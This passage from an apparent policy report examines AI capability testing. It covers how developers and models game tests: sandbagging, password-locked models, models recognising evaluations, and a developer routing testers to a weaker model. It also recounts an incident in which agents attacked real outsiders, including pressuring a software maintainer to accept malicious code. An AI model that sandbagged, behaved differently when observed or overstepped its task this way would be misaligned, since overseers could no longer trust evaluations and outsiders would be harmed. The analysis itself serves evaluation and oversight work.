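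The redactions matter most to readers who don't want to rely on METR's judgment. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny, METR used this index to estimate that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers who trust METR can accept that progress became about twice as fast, but the published data alone can't rule out almost no speed-up. The redacted evidence might not have settled the question either, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

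Deep access exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told its evaluator, METR. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from data in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was defensible but more reassuring than the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

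Supporters of voluntary access can fairly point out that Anthropic gave METR the private report, and that METR then used it to criticise the public one. Earlier criticism had not ended the relationship either. In May, METR (2026) had published a review finding that another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later, METR staff began their eleven weeks inside the company. One case can't show that developers never punish harsh reports, especially since Anthropic was publicly campaigning for outside scrutiny, but it is evidence against the idea that voluntary evaluators must flatter developers to be invited back.

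Critics can reply that Anthropic still decided which evidence everyone else would see. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a young science with no settled methods cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Anthropic answers that some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators can share reasoned conclusions instead. That is reasonable for information that really is dangerous or secret, but Anthropic also decided which information qualified.

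On 27 November Liam Byrne, the British MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December Anthropic refused to provide the full report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied that day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, same title). This second request is harder to refuse on the grounds Anthropic gave, because a confidential copy would help other developers only if it leaked. Mowshowitz wanted the US Congress to subpoena the company, although he thought the redactions were acceptable in exchange for the report.

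A legal power could probably have got the existing report to officials, but it is less clear that it would have produced the same evidence. Some of what METR saw, such as training data and scores for unreleased models, are records that a developer needs to build its products and would keep under any law. The company's forecasts and its estimates of how much AI speeds up its research are more like the optional test in the worked example. If a regulator could demand them and use them to delay a model, lawyers might advise staff to write fewer of them or discuss them only in person.

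Giving evidence to a government would not necessarily inform the public either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Under a compulsory scheme, officials could learn much more from test results while the public learned less than it did from METR's redacted report.

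### How to measure a loss of candour

Measuring how much testers missed would be a better way to tell whether compulsion makes developers less candid than counting the documents they hand over, because a company can supply thousands of pages and still leave out the one remark that would have changed the result. An institute could keep the safeguards-off version of each model it tested and retest it six months after release, on the same tasks and with the same token limit, using the best tools and prompts discovered since. The difference between the two scores would show how far the first test had underestimated the model. Some of that difference would reflect techniques that nobody knew about at the time of the first test, so the institute would need a comparison.

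A law that at first covered only one kind of danger would help show whether compulsory access makes tests less informative. Suppose developers had to give access and internal results for cyber capabilities, while biology tests stayed voluntary. If the testers' underestimate of capabilities grew from 5 percentage points to 15 in cybersecurity but stayed at 5 in biology, the duty would be the most likely cause, unless cyber tools had improved unusually fast. If it stayed level in both, the developers' engineers were probably still helping the testers. Legislators would also need a dated list of the internal tests each developer ran in both fields, starting at least a year before the law took effect, because the retests would not show whether companies had stopped looking for dangers themselves.

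## How companies prepare for a test they must pass

A developer can also change a test's result by working on the model before the testers get access. It might fix real faults, or it might leave them in place and train the model to do well on the test, which could produce the same score. Economists have worked out when tests encourage this kind of gaming, and regulators of cars, factories and banks have long dealt with it.

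### Secret questions and high pass marks

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks when people should know in advance what a test will cover, and compares the problem to deterring speeding drivers. Suppose the police can patrol only two miles of a ten-mile road, and the fine is 100. If they announce which two miles, drivers slow down there and speed on the other eight. If they keep the location secret, drivers face a 20% chance of a fine on every mile, or an expected fine of 20. That deters drivers who gain 10 from speeding on a mile, but not those who gain 50, whom the police would deter better by announcing the two miles. Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements of a test to students who find learning very hard, and be vaguer with those who learn easily.

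The same numbers apply to an institute that has time to check a model for only two of ten dangers. Suppose the developer loses 100 for each danger the testers find. If each repair costs 10, the developer will repair all ten dangers when the choice of topics is secret, but only two when it is announced. If each repair costs 50, a secret test will prompt no repairs unless the penalty rises above 250. A law could set a penalty that high more easily than a voluntary scheme could, so secret tests are more likely to prompt repairs when testing is compulsory.

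Secrecy also helps an institute learn about the model. If testers pick two of ten topics at random and find no danger in either, that is some evidence about the other eight, but it would be almost no evidence if the developer had known which two were coming. An institute might therefore prefer a secret test even when an announced one would lead the developer to fix more problems. But the topics have to be unpredictable, which becomes harder to ensure each time testers reuse a task.

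Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, assume that a company will fake its result whenever that pays, and conclude that the regulator should set the pass mark above the standard it cares about. Suppose products have true safety scores from 0 to 20, and the regulator wants to approve those with at least 10. Approval is worth 100 to the maker, and each faked point costs 20. With a pass mark of 10, the maker of a product with a true score of 6 would fake four points for 80 and win approval. With a pass mark of 15, even a product with a true score of 9 needs six faked points, which would cost 120, so its maker gives up. A product with a true score of 12 needs only three, which cost 60, and passes. Every acceptable product can still pass, although some do so by cheating, and makers of unacceptable products have no reason to cheat.

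Raising the pass mark works less well as faking gets cheaper. If faking costs 8 a point and approval is worth 100, even a pass mark of 20 would not deter the maker of the product that scores 9, which could fake the missing 11 points for 88. Perez-Richet and Skreta's remedy is to approve some unacceptable products. If this one had a 12% chance of approval without faking, its maker would gain nothing by cheating. When faking is free, no pass mark helps, and the regulator learns something useful only if it can detect the faking.

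A government would struggle to defend approving a random 12% of models it believed unsafe, but the point about cost still applies to AI developers. Faking a result may cost a developer little compared with the value of an early launch, so the main deterrent is the consequences of being caught. Compulsion makes a pass more valuable, but it can also make deceiving testers an offence. Under voluntary testing, a developer that deceives testers mainly risks its reputation, unless a general law against fraud or false statements applies.

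### Cars that recognised the laboratory

Carmakers must show that a new model meets American pollution limits before they can sell it in the United States. The standard test runs the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had passed the laboratory test, the first at about half the limit and the second at just over a third. The third car met the limit on most routes and exceeded it only in hilly country, so a diesel car could be fairly clean in ordinary driving.

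The two dirty cars were Volkswagens (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, about 590,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2016 contained software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only while it lasted. In normal driving, some of them emitted up to 40 times the limit. The test was so uniform that the software could identify it from a few readings. These included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the official violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

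The EPA's own routine checks had missed the problem. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group with no legal power over carmakers, came up with the road tests. It wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real use, and it gave the results to American regulators. Legal powers mattered more once the investigation began. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, or about $7,300 for each car, on top of earlier settlements worth billions. If cheating saved $1,000 a car, a purely calculating company facing a $7,300 penalty would still cheat whenever it put the chance of discovery below about 14%.

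Europe responded by changing the test. From September 2017 new diesel models also had to pass on the road, where they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and the ICCT (2016) reported that this margin would shrink to 1.5 by January 2020. Many earlier cars had emitted far more than that. Valverde Morales, Clairotte and colleagues (2020) tested the new models at the European Commission's own laboratory. Their paper, *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles*, concluded that the road tests had forced manufacturers to fit effective exhaust treatment. In this case, preparing for a test actually improved the cars.

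Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) checked this without the manufacturers' involvement in *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*. They followed cars along Slovenian roads in a vehicle fitted with measuring instruments and used the cars' number plates to look up their age and type. Diesel cars built for the road tests emitted 86% less nitrogen oxide than the models just before them. Nobody had entered these cars for a test, so software that looked for the official procedure would not have detected it.

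European law required emissions tests both before and after 2017, so the legal duty can't explain the improvement. The new test probably explains much of it, although the Volkswagen scandal had also made regulators more suspicious and manufacturers more afraid to cheat. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) also links the improvement to the new test, and notes that every manufacturer had been involved in excess emissions. The ICCT still finds that diesel cars certified to the best standards sometimes emit two to four times the limit.

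### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit and could close any that didn't, but each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Many paid less than it would have cost to take the measurements properly, which suggests that auditors often made them up.

The audit reports were almost uninformative. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention. According to a summary of the study by Duflo and colleagues, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but 59% did. If the auditors never invented a violation, 52 of every 93 factories with a clean report were over the limit, so a clean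 report lowered the chance of a violation only from 59% to 56%.

The researchers worked with the state regulator to test a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 factories. In each of two regions, they randomly assigned half the factories to the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system assigned an auditor to each factory at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. A technical agency repeated 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the rechecks.

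Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut that share to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

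Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, we can't tell how much each one contributed. But factories in both groups had to submit an audit and faced the same penalties, so the difference came from how the audits worked. Truthful readings also gave grounds for imposing those penalties, which is a point in favour of compulsion.

The Gujarat evidence applies most directly to private audits of AI developers, such as those Illinois will require from 2028. If developers choose and pay their auditors, they could recreate the old Gujarat system, even with better-qualified auditors. A government institute takes no fees from developers but relies on their goodwill, so it would still help to have someone else repeat part of its work.

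### The dispute over bank stress tests

People in American banking still argue about whether a compulsory test should be predictable. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe imaginary recession. A bank with larger estimated losses must keep more capital, which is money from shareholders and past profits that can absorb losses. This makes the test expensive for banks, and for years they complained that they could not see the models the Fed used to estimate their losses.

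Banking groups sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests in December 2024, the same month that the Fed said it would revise them. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed publishing its models and the coming year's hypothetical recession for comment. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the tests had suffered from limited transparency, unreasonable swings from year to year and no meaningful way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). She also regretted that it had taken a lawsuit to make the board act.

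Michael Barr, another member of the board, opposed the change. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicts that banks would game the test and that it would become an "ossified exercise" that gives false comfort. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, reports that he has also compared disclosure to handing out test questions in advance. He points out that banks already knew a good deal about how the test worked.

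To illustrate his worry, suppose the Fed's model predicts a 5% loss on each of two types of loan, but one of them would really lose 10%. A bank that can study the model might move $50 billion from the safer type to the riskier one, perhaps because it pays more interest. The predicted loss would stay the same, but the real loss would rise by $2.5 billion. Supporters of disclosure can answer that outside experts might spot the mistake and persuade the Fed to correct it, whereas a secret model can stay wrong for years. Both could happen, and the outcome would depend on whether the Fed corrected its models faster than banks exploited them.

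Disclosure also delays updates. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider public comments when revising its models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) objects that this froze the requirements at outdated levels, and says he had expected public comment to make the tests stagnate.

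The Fed's board approved the final changes by six votes to one on 30 September. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed will seek comments every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to a Chinese news report by 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the averaging will begin in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. It is too early to know whether banks will exploit what they learn.

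The dispute shows how a legal duty can make a test more predictable. Banks had a strong claim to see the models used in the test because the results determined how much capital they had to hold. An AI developer whose launch depended on a government test could make the same claim, and a court might agree that it should know the standard. An institute with voluntary access has no power to punish anyone, so it can keep its tasks secret with little legal risk. Waiting for comments would also hurt AI tests more than bank tests, since AISI's network simulations became too easy within months.

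### A ranking that developers gamed without a law

AI developers have also gamed tests that no law required. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking the public to choose between two anonymous answers to the same question. Developers cared about the rankings because journalists and customers did. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), drawing on records of two million comparisons, found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images.

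Choosing the best of many scores raises a company's ranking even if its models are no better. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. That difference was well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies. If luck typically moves a score by about 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ from one another, so choosing the best one raises the score further. Two versions of a second model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

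Singh and colleagues then measured the effect of teaching to the test by training versions of a model with different amounts of Arena data and trying them on a separate set of questions resembling the Arena's. Raising the Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to that style of question. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models competed on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and tested Cohere's models as well as using rivals' results.

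A developer that wants a quick launch would prefer its model to score low, not high, on a test for dangerous capabilities, but it could use the same methods. With a good imitation of the government's tasks, it could try many versions internally and submit the one that scored lowest. Manheim writes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often target known tests by training on similar material, so auditors may need to keep their tests private. Keeping tests private makes it harder for the public to check whether they are any good.

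### China's compulsory tests for chatbots

China's tests for public chatbots are the closest example of routine compulsory testing before an AI product's release. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots that could influence public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. They have filed hundreds. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical standard that lists 31 risks, including threats to state power, discrimination, business misconduct and privacy violations. A national standard with the same general approach took effect in November 2025.

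Under the 2024 standard, a company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It draws 1,000 at random, and the chatbot must answer at least 90% of them acceptably. In separate sets, the chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

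Officials also ask questions of their own. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that the regulator's local offices were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. An employee of one company said its model failed the first time without a clear explanation. The company asked other companies for advice, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. Companies also removed sensitive material from their training data and built filters that blocked certain words.

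Most of this is hard to call gaming. The regulator wants a chatbot that doesn't give the public forbidden answers, and a filter that blocks them achieves that even if the underlying model could produce them. But a filter may hide a dangerous capability without removing it. Someone who steals the model or gets past the filter could still use the model to attack a network, and if the developer publishes the weights, a filter on its own servers no longer protects anyone. Testing for forbidden content is also much easier than testing for dangerous capabilities. Officials can judge most chatbot answers in seconds, but a simulated network attack can take a model hours.

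The Chinese system shows that a state can make hundreds of companies test their products before release, and that companies will work hard to pass tests whose questions are hidden. It gives little evidence about whether the same companies would hide a model's ability to build weapons or attack networks, because its tests were not designed to detect that ability.

### Hiding an ability and removing it

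Developers can make a model look less dangerous with very little effort. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. The models did so while maintaining their performance on general questions. The password-locked models described earlier hide an ability more thoroughly.

The developer might not need to change the model. Volkswagen's software had to guess from the steering wheel that the car was in a laboratory, but a company that runs a model on its own servers may know which account belongs to the government, and could send that account's questions to a weaker version. No such case has come to light in government testing. Several employees would have to keep quiet, and outsiders might notice after release that the public model did much better than the one the government tested.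 But the switch would be technically easy, and Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when cheating is easy, raising the pass mark does least good and detection matters most.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* that training on a few good examples is often enough to restore a locked ability. Testers need at least AL2 access to try this on a developer's servers, so a law that guaranteed only the right to ask questions would do little to prevent this form of cheating.

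A lower score can also reflect a real change in the model. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement between the two models, and the new one was still far more capable at hacking.

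If the material is missing from the model's training, the model should also do worse on hacking tasks that Moonshot never used, and retraining it on a few examples should not restore all of the lost ability. If Moonshot had trained the model to fail that particular test, the model would do better on unfamiliar tasks or after a little retraining. Moonshot published the model's weights in November, so anyone can download the model and run both checks without the company's permission. Outsiders could also retrain the model on the missing material, so even a real reduction in its hacking ability may not last.

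Testers should therefore check whether an improvement extends beyond the test before they call a drop in a score gaming. A government that punished developers for preparing would discourage changes like the one Moonshot made.

### What makes a test easy to game

The cases outside AI differ in many ways, but gaming was worst where companies could predict the test or choose who ran it, and where few people checked the results elsewhere.

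| Test | Legal duty? | What the company knew or controlled | Checks outside the main test | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory test of diesel cars, before the scandal | Yes | The exact pattern of driving | Few road tests | Software recognised the test for years |
| European road tests, from 2017 | Yes | General conditions, but no exact pattern | Independent tests of cars in use | Nitrogen oxides fell by 86% |
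| Gujarat audits, old system | Yes | The choice and pay of the auditor | No routine rechecks | 29% of audits falsely reported compliance |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Yes | Neither the auditor nor the dates of rechecks | Unannounced rechecks of 20% of readings | About 6% did so |
| Chatbot Arena, early 2025 | No | Which private version to publish | No guarantee that the public version matched | Meta tested 27 versions before one release |

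Europe and Gujarat changed their tests but kept the legal duty the same, and honesty improved in both places. Developers gamed Chatbot Arena even though no law required them to take part. This is good evidence that a test's design matters more than its legal basis, although it comes from a few well-known cases, not a fair sample. Researchers write more about tests that went badly wrong than about tests that quietly work, so the table can't be used to estimate how often compulsory tests fail.

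Compulsion can also raise the stakes of a test. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found that teachers in American schools became more likely to cheat, for instance by changing pupils' answers, as the rewards for high scores grew, according to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*. Some schools also changed who took the test. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, compared the punishments in 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended two pupils. Schools usually punished the weaker pupil more harshly, but the gap grew during the testing period, and only in the grades that took the tests. A long suspension could keep a weak pupil at home on test day. The AI developer's equivalent of changing who takes the test would be the "bait-and-switch" that the Ada Lovelace Institute feared.

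AISI's cyber tests already avoid one of these weaknesses, because the institute keeps building new tasks. But the developer still controls the copy of the model being tested. If a law added the power to delay a launch and changed nothing else, developers would have more reason to game a test they already partly control. If testers could also confirm that they had the same model the public would get, and developers could not predict the tasks, that power would make fixing the model a safer way to pass than gaming the test.

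## Whether models behave differently when they are tested

An AI model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it to, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised an emissions test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which OpenAI's o3 began to reason about the evaluation process after training that aimed only to make it more capable. If a model that recognises tests behaves better in them than in ordinary use, a government could get misleading results even when the developer has done nothing wrong.

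### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Recognising a test distorts the result only if it changes how the model behaves. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and one that does mention it may still behave as usual.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of tests overall. Testers who run 100 scenarios will probably see it misbehave at least once, but they will think the misbehaviour is five times rarer than it is. If it recognises 98% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.2% overall, and the testers will have an 82% chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 100 scenarios. If a model recognises every test but behaves as it would in real situations, it will misbehave in 10% of tests, and the result will be accurate.

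Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises two studies that found little effect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they thought they were being observed. Knecht and colleagues found that when a model said it was being tested, this had limited effect on its behaviour. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test changed safety-relevant behaviour. Those experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers altered the signal instead of waiting for the model to mention the test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) concludes that detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it and having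 an internal signal that researchers can adjust may vary partly independently, so testers who measure one of these can't assume the others.

### Four ways to measure awareness

The simplest way to find out whether models can recognise a test is to ask them. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked nine leading models which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

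Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the transcripts and questions changed. Developers have since replaced the newest of these models, and the replacements would probably score higher.

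Small choices in the method also affect the results. A set of questions that worked well on one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. In Li and colleagues' comparison, every model rated transcripts of Claude as more like real use than transcripts of GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model that produced a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in their ratings of real conversations, when it should have explained none. Models that appear to recognise a test may therefore be partly recognising a writing style.

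Li and colleagues treat a model's answer to a direct question as an upper limit on its awareness, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. But the question itself suggests to the model that it may be in a test, and the limit holds only if the model answers honestly.

Reading a model's written reasoning avoids the leading question, but it gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognises a test, because the model may not write down that it has. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, models that don't produce written reasoning mentioned tests in under 1% of runs, but their behaviour didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware. Awareness can also change a great deal during training. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced it rose from 20% to 80%.

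Researchers can instead train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on the numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt, and check whether the probe can separate tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could do this in all six models studied, with scores above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that the signals remain when researchers rewrite the prompts, so they don't come only from a test's format. But a successful probe shows only that the model contains this information, which the model may not use. Probing also requires access to the model's internal states, which outside testers rarely have for closed models.

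The remaining method is to compare behaviour in realistic and artificial settings. This measures what testers care about most, but the realistic setting is usually still a test. A model that recognised both as tests would behave equally well in both, so the comparison would not show whether it behaves differently outside tests.

Models also seem to be most aware of being tested in the scenarios where that awareness most undermines the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with little supervision and discovering unethical information. These scenarios are unusual in ordinary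 use, so they are good evidence to a model that it may be in a test.

### AISI's search for sabotage

AISI's study of research sabotage, which it first described in November 2025, shows how much work it takes to make a test realistic. The study examined the risk that a model used as a research assistant inside an AI company might secretly sabotage the company's safety research. Souly and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 on research tasks that the models could sabotage. They varied the purpose and method of the research, whether it would change the tested model or a different one, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. Another AI model played the user and simulated the tools' output.

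To make the setting convincing, the researchers studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and imitated its tools and the way it handles requests. They then took tasks that AISI staff had given to the real Claude Code and ran them in the imitation. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, even the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The sabotage tasks were harder to disguise. Every model that judged them rated them as more test-like than ordinary work, even in the improved setting. Some of that difference may be harmless, since such tasks would look just as odd in real use.

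The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged some runs, but every flagged run that a person checked was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to do research they objected to, which is much easier for a developer to notice than secret sabotage. The result is good evidence against frequent sabotage in tasks like these. It is weaker evidence about a model that would act only when confident of not getting caught, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge.

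In the same study, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when the researchers asked directly, the early Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling the sabotage tests from real use, by two or three percentage points in some settings. Counting only mentions would have wrongly suggested that the newer model was less able to recognise a test.

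### Models that hide what they can do

A model may behave better than usual in a test of conduct, or do worse than it can in a test of dangerous capabilities. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that its developer would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it had to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also finds that information about a test's consequences can make models underperform, even if nobody has trained them to deceive.

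The mathematics experiment resembles a compulsory test in which a high score for dangerous capabilities blocks a release. But the researchers gave the model a goal that conflicted with scoring high. The experiment shows that a leading model can work out from such a goal that it should fail the test, but it doesn't show that a model would fail deliberately to secure its own release without being prompted.

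AISI has examined how testers might catch a model that underperforms when tested. In its auditing game of December 2025, Taylor and colleagues had a red team of researchers build password-locked models, and a blue team tried to identify which models were underperforming. The exercise covered ten detection methods.

The red team trained its models to imitate weaker ones, which defeated the methods that relied on queries alone. A weak model and a strong model imitating it can give the same answers, so asking more questions doesn't help much. The game also included models with harmless quirks, which set off false alarms. Probes of internal activity looked promising, but the blue team had trouble interpreting and calibrating them, so it couldn't fully trust the results.

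Further training worked best. Training on a single correct example of the kind of task being tested restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. The blue team could also treat an unusually large improvement after training as a warning sign, although a model that isn't sandbagging can improve sharply too.

The method could be less effective in practice for two reasons. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that reasons about its situation and decides to underperform. Testers also need a correct example, which they can easily write for a routine hacking task but may not have for a task that no human has completed, where a hidden ability would matter most.

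### AISI's July incident

In July 2026, models harmed one of AISI's own tests by trying too hard to succeed. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and found no resulting harm.

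AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some attempts, a faulty prompt had also made it appear that no permitted solution existed. That may have pushed the agents towards forbidden solutions, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct.

Mythos 5 described the real people it was targeting as "personas" invented for the exercise. It had detected that it was in a test, and it seems to have behaved badly because it classed everyone involved as fictional. Testers usually worry about the opposite effect, that a model will behave well because it detects a test.

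*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the model really made that mistake. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone.

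After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Of the six other models in the comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, while the other five frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Asking a model how it ought to behave is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does.

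Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 12% of its answers, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the whole setting was artificial, although Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task. Their evidence is indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

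### Why the newer models' results are ambiguous

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent could attack someone outside its assigned task. They repeated each scenario between two and five times per model. The results for behaviour were:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
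| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
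| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked difficult, and OpenAI's more capable models attacked more often. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

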